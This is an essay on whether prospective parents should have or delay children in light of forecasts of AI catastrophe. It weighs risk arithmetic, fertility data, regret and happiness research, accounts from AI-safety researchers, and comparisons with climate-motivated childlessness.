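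These figures cover only the AI risk, not illness, accidents or anything else that can kill a child. A real hazard would also vary over time. If the whole 20% risk fell in the child's first five years, the chance of reaching five would drop from 95% to 80%, but the chance of reaching eighteen would drop only from 82% to 80%. In the fourth row, the figure for reaching eighteen is less reliable than the one for reaching five, because it assumes that the danger continues at 11% a year after the first decade. If the danger ended then, the chance of reaching eighteen would be 30%.

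### Is there little to lose?

One forum reply argued that prospective parents have almost nothing to lose. If so, the exact odds of catastrophe hardly matter. The choice matters mainly if the world survives, so couples should plan for that outcome.

This reasoning suits a pension, which is worth very little to someone who dies before retirement, but a child's life has value, good or bad, in every year before a catastrophe. Happy years count in favour of having the child even if a catastrophe follows. Anguish for the parents counts against it, and they would feel some of that anguish even if no catastrophe came, because nobody knows in advance whether one will. The child also loses something by dying young, even if a short life is worth having.

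AI could also lead to bad outcomes short of extinction, a few of which may be worse than death. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees roughly a one in four chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Such a future would not be good, but people do raise happy children under authoritarian governments, and their lives would still matter.

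A better version of the argument compares the regret of having no child when no catastrophe comes with the regret of having a child when one does. Let G be how much worse the first outcome is than having had a child, C how much worse the second is than having had none, and p the chance of catastrophe during childhood. Having a child leads to less expected regret when (1 − p)G is greater than pC.

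With the 18% risk from the table's third row, C has to be about four and a half times as bad as G before regret favours staying childless. With the 89% risk from the fourth row, G has to be nearly eight times as bad as C before regret favours having the child. Reasonable people could disagree a lot about these ratios. Someone who badly wanted children might grieve for forty years over not having any, while a sudden catastrophe would leave parents no time to regret having a child. A slow catastrophe, in which parents watch a child suffer, could be far worse than childlessness. G may be close to zero for a couple who never much wanted children. The comparison covers only the parents' regrets, so it can't settle whether having the child would be fair to the child.

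### Early costs and later rewards

To see how much the early burdens matter to the bad-bet argument, suppose that the first three years are each worth −2 to the parents and the next fifteen are each worth +1. With no risk of catastrophe, the total is +9. If we weight each year by the chance that the family reaches the start of it, the total is still about +7.5 at the hazard implied by a 20% chance of catastrophe over twenty years. It is slightly below zero at the hazard implied by a 70% chance over ten years, and about −3.3 at Williams's hazard.

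With these invented numbers, early losses count against having a baby now only if the danger is both very large and very close. Even then, the argument works only if the first years are bad on the whole, and plenty of parents would deny that. One mother on the forums had assumed before her first child that it wouldn't be worth it if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt, very deeply, that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She was speaking only for herself, but parents like her have hardly any early losses for later years to make up for.

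Short timelines can also be a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo advises people who are going to have children to do so soon. A commenter on the 2022 question argued that an earlier birth leaves more time for the rewards of parenthood, and that rapid changes in AI may demand a lot of parents' attention, which is easier to spare when the children are older.

Whether to hurry or wait depends a lot on what the couple would do with more information. If they would have a child whatever they learned, waiting mostly loses them time. If they would decide differently in 2029 after an uneventful 2027 and 2028, waiting could be useful. But the forecasts may move again without giving them a clear answer, and Mowshowitz warns against plans that have no fallback if the expected events of 2027 don't happen.

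### The price of waiting

Waiting five years to try for a baby lowers a woman's chance of having one more at thirty-five than at thirty. The demographer Henri Leridon estimated in 2004 that 91% of women who start trying at thirty will conceive naturally within four years and carry the baby to a live birth, compared with 84% of those who start at thirty-five and 64% at forty. He also estimated that fertility treatment makes up for only about half of the births lost by waiting from thirty to thirty-five, and less than a third of those lost by waiting from thirty-five to forty.

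By comparison, five years at a hazard of 1.1% a year carry a risk of about 5%. The risk of ending up without a child is close to that for a woman of thirty and about four times as large for a woman of thirty-five. But the two losses are so different that comparing their probabilities isn't enough to make the decision.

Freezing eggs reduces the risk of waiting but doesn't remove it. In 2022 doctors at a New York University clinic reported on 543 patients who had come back to use their frozen eggs. On average they had first frozen eggs at about thirty-eight, and 39% of them had a baby from frozen eggs. The share was 51% among women who were under thirty-eight when they froze their eggs, and 70% among women in that younger group who thawed at least twenty. So freezing works best for women who do it fairly young and store a lot of eggs, but even then it doesn't guarantee a baby.

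### Earlier expectations of the end

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise writes that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child, given the risk of nuclear war. The priest said yes, and the friend was born. Wise notes that many groups in history have wrongly believed the world was about to end or change completely, and she doesn't want to be a crackpot who fails to prepare her children for a fairly normal future.

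A commenter called the story of the priest a sleight of hand and asked whether there would have been a baby boom in the 1990s if priests had said no. The friend is glad to exist, but people born after a delay would have been glad too.

The fact that nuclear war didn't happen is only weak evidence that the people who feared it were wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly judged it to be false. Someone else on duty might have judged differently. Suppose that in 1980 a person thought it equally likely that the decade's risk of nuclear war was 20% or 1%. The probability of a decade without war would be 80% if the first estimate was right and 99% if the second was. After a decade without war, the person should still give the 20% estimate about a 45% chance of being right. Past survival is also weak evidence about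 extinction risks because, if a feared extinction had happened, nobody would be here to count it.

Failed religious prophecies are stronger evidence, because the believers were so sure. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and by the next morning they were clearly wrong. Repeated failures like this are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of a date, but they give less reason to doubt a 20% forecast based on what machines can already do.

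By the same reasoning, how much a couple could learn by waiting depends on the forecast. Suppose they are evenly split between Williams's 70% risk within three years and a risk of 1%. If three years pass without a slowdown or a catastrophe, they should give Williams's view only about a 23% chance. If they are instead unsure about a forecast of 20% over twenty years, they will be three years older after the same wait but will have learned almost nothing about whether that forecast is right.

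## What does the choice cost parents and their work?

Some people who work on AI risk have had fewer children because of it. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2022 that he had not had a second child because his timelines had shortened. He had once put the chance of advanced AI by 2040 at 30%, then at more than 70%, and by 2022 he expected it even sooner. He thought a lot depended on whether a person was doing something to reduce the risk and whether a child would get in the way, as he thought one would in his case.

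He may have changed his mind since. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Kokotajlo was asked how he lived with his forecasts. He said he still had nightmares but also had his wife, his kids and his friends. The plural "kids" suggests a second child, though he didn't explain it. A calmer forecast is unlikely to be the reason, because he then expected superintelligence around 2028. His group moved its date to 2034 in an update at the end of December 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, but by April he was moving his own dates earlier again. Anyone who based the size of their family on these forecasts would have had to reconsider several times.

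The forum member who was expecting a baby in 2022 despite a grim forecast had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. Two people with grim forecasts and related jobs thus made different choices, and neither has published anything showing how the choice affected their work.

### Ambition and small children

Anna Salamon and Oliver Habryka, two organisers in the community that worries about AI, once discussed online whether people who care about existential risk should have children. Nobody recorded it, but the announcement, *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk*, summarises their positions. Habryka thinks that reducing the risk will take very ambitious projects, and that people who have children tend to stop attempting them and lose much of their freedom to change plans.

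Salamon thinks most human activity is "fake", meaning that its real motive isn't the stated one. Someone who works on AI risk may mostly be trying to avoid feeling afraid or to feel important, and she thinks such work is worth far less, particularly on a subject where it's so easy to be confused. She suspects that almost everyone has a deep, often barely conscious desire for children, and that people who act on it have a better chance of doing real work.

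Both could be right, since a child might reduce the hours a person works and improve the work they do in the remaining hours. But both positions are guesses about psychology, as one commenter complained, and the commenters looked for data.

One commenter spent an hour researching the 2020 *Forbes* list of the most powerful women. The commenter found family information for 95 of them, of whom 25 (26%) had no children, compared with about 15% of American women. At face value, a woman without children was about twice as likely as a mother to be on the list. But many of the women weren't American, and some may have children later. Very ambitious women may also want children less, in which case motherhood isn't what kept other women off the list.

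Another commenter had read many biographies and found that historically important politicians and entrepreneurs nearly always had children. Others replied that most people have children, and that many of these figures were men whose wives did the childcare. The agronomist Norman Borlaug, for instance, travelled the world while his wife brought up their children.

A commenter suggested looking for a natural experiment, such as one involving infertility, and economists have one. Petter Lundborg and colleagues (2017) compared Danish women whose first round of IVF succeeded with women whose first round failed, which is partly a matter of luck. The women who had children as a result earned less, and the loss lasted. Earnings are a poor measure of research, though. Allison Morgan and colleagues (2021) measured research more directly by matching the publication records of 3,064 academics in computer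 science, history and business to the dates when they became parents. Mothers published less for a while after a birth, which explained most of the gap in publications between men and women. Parents overall published slightly more than non-parents, though this could easily be due to who becomes a parent.

A temporary drop matters little over a forty-year career, but it matters a great deal to someone who thinks the next three years will decide everything and that their own work could make a difference. The work-based argument against having children therefore depends heavily on short timelines. It's stronger for women, at least while mothers do more of the childcare.

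Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, thinks it is fine for people to make big personal decisions as they like, even if their work suffers, and also fine to care more about the work than about fulfilment in their personal lives. She doubts, especially for mothers, that parenthood makes people more productive. One compromise she mentions is spending a lot of money on childcare. The amount would have to be large, because another effective altruist parent wrote that a couple with a small child easily spent forty hours a week on childcare between them, on top of daycare.

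Wise also warns that it would be corrosive if people in the field came to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication. Someone who wanted to look serious would then have a reason to stay childless even if a child would barely affect their work, and people who want families might avoid the field.

A commenter on the Salamon and Habryka discussion guessed that children usually do take something away from other big projects, that pressuring people not to have them is harmful, and that people deny the first claim because they believe the second. These guesses seem about right. People can accept Wise's warning and still acknowledge that babies take time.

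### Choices that people make in despair

In her 2022 essay *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Salamon suggests that how much of normal life to suspend depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping a night's sleep can make sense for a problem that needs solving in five hours, but not for one that will take a year. She thought the most dangerous period for AI might be only a couple of years away or more than thirty, and that nobody had an accurate map of how to make AI safe. So she wanted people to keep up their general abilities, friendships and interests. She also didn't want them to shelve their hopes for children when AI risk seemed to demand it, though she called this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

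In the comments, Salamon wrote that she had really wanted to try for a child in about 2016 but decided she probably shouldn't, because of short timelines and her own usefulness. She had thought hard about whether she could live with the decision and asked people who knew her well, and for a few years it seemed to work. Eventually she fell into "a sort of bleached out depression" and had difficulty caring about anything. The experience left her wary of plans to have children "after the Singularity", once superintelligence has transformed the world, especially for people near the end of their fertile years.

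This is one person's explanation of her own mood, and she says the connection was very hard to perceive directly. She can't know how she would have felt with a small child and the same fears. But her case is useful because she did most of what a careful person would do in deciding not to have a child, and she still seems to have lost some of the motivation she had hoped to protect.

Rob Bensinger, who shares her concern about AI, objected to treating family life and AI as separate matters, because parents who want to see their children go to college have an ordinary reason to stop AI from killing them before then. After reading her story, he moved towards her view on having children and wondered whether he was making a similar mistake.

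Another commenter argued that some people are good enough for a job in AI safety if they work obsessively for sixty hours a week but not if they work thirty-five, and that for them it might be worth risking burnout. Salamon replied that this would make sense if one project mattered above all others and there were only a year or two left. She had once believed something similar. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because by then so many others would have joined that her own part would be negligible, but in 2022 she still didn't think her part was negligible.

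Her argument is much weaker for someone who is sure the danger will peak within three years, because by her own test a short emergency justifies more sacrifice. A woman of twenty-eight could wait those three years to have children with fairly little risk to her fertility, but a woman of thirty-nine who waited might well find she could no longer have them.

### When is it fair to blame the mood?

Critics sometimes suggest that people in an anxious community frighten one another until they are more pessimistic than the evidence warrants, and that somebody then makes an irreversible choice because of the mood. Salamon describes part of how this could happen. Calling something an emergency gives people a reason to pass the message on at once, so alarming claims spread further than calm ones, whether or not they are true. People also reason worse when they feel rushed. A reader who later reviewed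 her essay admitted finding emergencies attractive because they force every move and leave no awkward trade-offs to think about.

The writer Nadia Asparouhova asks what leads a social movement to turn against having children, and uses climate, effective altruism and AI risk as examples. If people in such a movement talk mostly to one another, they can easily mistake each other's fear for independent evidence.

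But as Salamon points out, none of this shows that the fear is wrong. Calm spreads between people too, and someone whose friends all think AI is a fad may have looked at the evidence far less than someone whose friends are terrified. Calling the fear despair is fair when a person can't say what they expect to happen or by when, or when their estimate rises and falls with what they read that day. If they have given a probability, looked at the opposing arguments and kept the same view for a year, calling it despair only avoids answering them. A person can also have a well-reasoned forecast and be depressed, and the depression may still distort how they imagine life with a child.

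Some people describe the distress as an illness they needed help with. On a forum for effective altruists, one person whose AI timelines had shortened by about twenty years within a few months compared the experience to receiving a terminal diagnosis, with the same uncertainty and some of the isolation. They went to counselling, and antidepressants helped. They moved into AI work and gave all their donations to reducing existential risk. They also spent somewhat more freely and threw more parties, but they were still saving for retirement. Another person in the discussion gave tips about pension accounts and briefly mentioned being torn about having children.

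Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said in a podcast that he doesn't save for retirement and hasn't contributed to his account for a decade (Wilkins, 2026, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*). He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years above 50%, though he doesn't think it's inevitable.

Someone who stops saving for a pension because he expects catastrophe can start again if he is wrong. Suppose he stops at thirty-five, resumes at forty-five and retires at sixty-five. With a return of 5% a year after inflation, he would have to save about twice as much each year to catch up with someone who had never stopped. That would be hard but possible, and most people could also work longer or live on less. A woman who puts off having children from thirty-five to forty-five can't make up for the delay with more effort, and frozen eggs help only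 some of the time. Being wrong by ten years is therefore a much worse mistake about children than about a pension, so the same forecast can justify giving up on a pension without justifying giving up on having children.

### The comparison with climate change

Researchers have studied people who hesitate to have children because of climate change far more than people who hesitate because of AI. In a survey of 10,000 people aged sixteen to twenty-five in ten countries, 39% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. The New Republic reported that the figure was 47% in the Philippines and 48% in Brazil. Older Americans without children rarely give the environment as a major reason, at 6%, compared with 26% of those under fifty who don't plan to have any, according to a Pew survey quoted in Slashdot's *Is It Ethical to Have Children in the Face of Climate Change?*

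People who tell a survey they are hesitant to have children may still have them, especially if they answered at sixteen. Hope Dillarstone and colleagues (2023) reviewed thirteen studies with about 10,800 participants, and in twelve of them, people who were more concerned about climate change tended to want fewer children or none. Some were afraid for the child, and others thought another person would make climate change worse. Most of this research measured attitudes only once, so it can't show whether the worry came before the reluctance.

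The evidence on births is better. Ben Lockwood, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald (2024) followed thousands of British adults who had no children at the start. Those with no interest in living in an environmentally friendly way were about 50% more likely to have a child than deeply committed environmentalists. The gap remained after adjusting for age, education, marital status, health, optimism and other differences. A gap this large is a reason not to dismiss such worries as mere talk. But the study measured commitment to a green lifestyle, not fear of disaster, and committed environmentalists may differ from other people in ways the survey didn't record.

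Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in 2021 that nobody who really wants children should forgo them over the climate. In *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change*, he accepts that warming will be very bad, mostly for poor farmers in hot countries, but says that a child in a rich country will probably live much as people there do now. He also considers a hypothetical 1% chance that the scientific consensus is wrong and the planet becomes uninhabitable. He replies that the risk of nuclear war was at times probably higher than that when his parents had him, and he is grateful that they did.

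He also answers people who worry about the carbon their child would emit. If 5% of people in the last generation had stayed childless for the climate's sake, he estimates, emissions would have fallen by only 1% or 2%, and the loss of voters who care about the climate would have given Donald Trump the 2020 presidential election. Parents could instead pay roughly $30,000 to remove a child's lifetime emissions from the air.

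Little of this carries over to AI. Alexander's case rests on the claim that climate change won't end the world, but people disagree about whether AI will. Someone who would accept a 1% risk might not accept a 20% risk. A baby adds carbon but doesn't similarly make an AI catastrophe more likely, so people worried about AI have no guilt of that kind to offset. The point about voters also works only if there is time for the children to grow up. One person in the Salamon and Habryka discussion called children a long-term investment in AI research, since the children of parents who worry about AI are more likely to worry about it too. But a child born in 2027 won't be doing research before the late 2040s, long after the dates their parents fear most.

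A different part of the climate debate, about whether people's stated reasons are sincere, does apply to AI. Many of Alexander's readers told him that nobody really gives up children for the climate and that the climate is just an excuse to avoid the responsibility. In his follow-up post (also released as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2021), he reports that other readers said they had been seriously considering forgoing children and that his essay had made them think again. People who only wanted an excuse would have had no reason to reconsider because of an argument about sea levels. Some of the people who say they are childless because of AI may never have wanted children much, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

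### Regret and happiness

Most parents say they would have children again. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 7% of American parents aged 45 and over said they would have no children if they could start over. Konrad Piotrowski (2021) found more regret among younger parents in Poland, at 13.6% in one national sample and 10.7% in another. Parents may be reluctant to admit regret even in an anonymous survey, so the true figures could be higher.

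Whether people without children regret it depends on why they have none. In the Gallup poll, about half of childless Americans over forty-five said they would have at least one child if they could start over, but the childless respondents included people who had wanted children and couldn't have them. In a survey of Michigan adults, Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal (2022) looked separately at people who had never wanted children. Among respondents over seventy, this group was no more likely than parents to wish their lives had gone differently, and if anything slightly less likely.

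Someone who gives up having children because of AI doesn't fit either group well. They wanted a child, unlike the contented people in Michigan, but chose not to have one, unlike a couple who tried for years and failed. If no catastrophe comes, I expect them to be more troubled than people who never wanted children.

Studies of parents' happiness mostly find small differences. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone (2014) used polls of 1.8 million Americans and found that, after adjusting for income, marriage, health and other factors, people with children at home rated their lives about as highly as people without. Parents felt more joy and more stress day to day. Those adjustments can't fully correct for selection, because people who are already happier or better off are more likely to become parents. Mikko Myrskylä and Rachel Margolis (2014) partly avoided this problem by following the same people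 over time in Britain and Germany. Happiness rose in the years around a first birth and then fell back to roughly its earlier level.

On average, having a child seems to affect long-term happiness less than either hopeful or frightened people expect. But most of the parents studied weren't expecting the world to end, and an average is a poor guide for someone who has wanted children since they were young.

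### A home full of dread

Having a child can also make the fear worse, because there is one more person to fear for. Kokotajlo's nightmares continued after he had children. A person who is barely coping now could cope much worse with a baby and little sleep.

A parent's anxiety may also harm the child. In the discussion *would you have a baby in 2024*, one commenter said people shouldn't raise a child amid extreme anxiety, but admitted that this is easier said than done. Anxious parents tend to have anxious children, which could be due to shared genes alone. Thalia Eley and colleagues (2015) tested this with nearly 900 Swedish families in which a parent was a twin. A teenager is as closely related genetically to a parent's identical twin as to the parent, so if genes were the main cause, the teenager's anxiety should resemble the aunt's or uncle's about as much as the parent's. It resembled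 the parent's more, which suggests that children pick up anxiety from living with an anxious parent. Part of the resemblance may instead come from anxious teenagers worrying their parents.

Parents can do something about this without changing their forecasts. Wise's family says little about AI at home, and she writes that her children seem to worry more about climate change and the pandas because they have heard more about those from people outside the family. One daughter became interested in extinction after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to check the window for asteroids. Wise still sends her children to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier out of it. But she takes them travelling more, even when they miss lessons, and tries to live as if life might be short.
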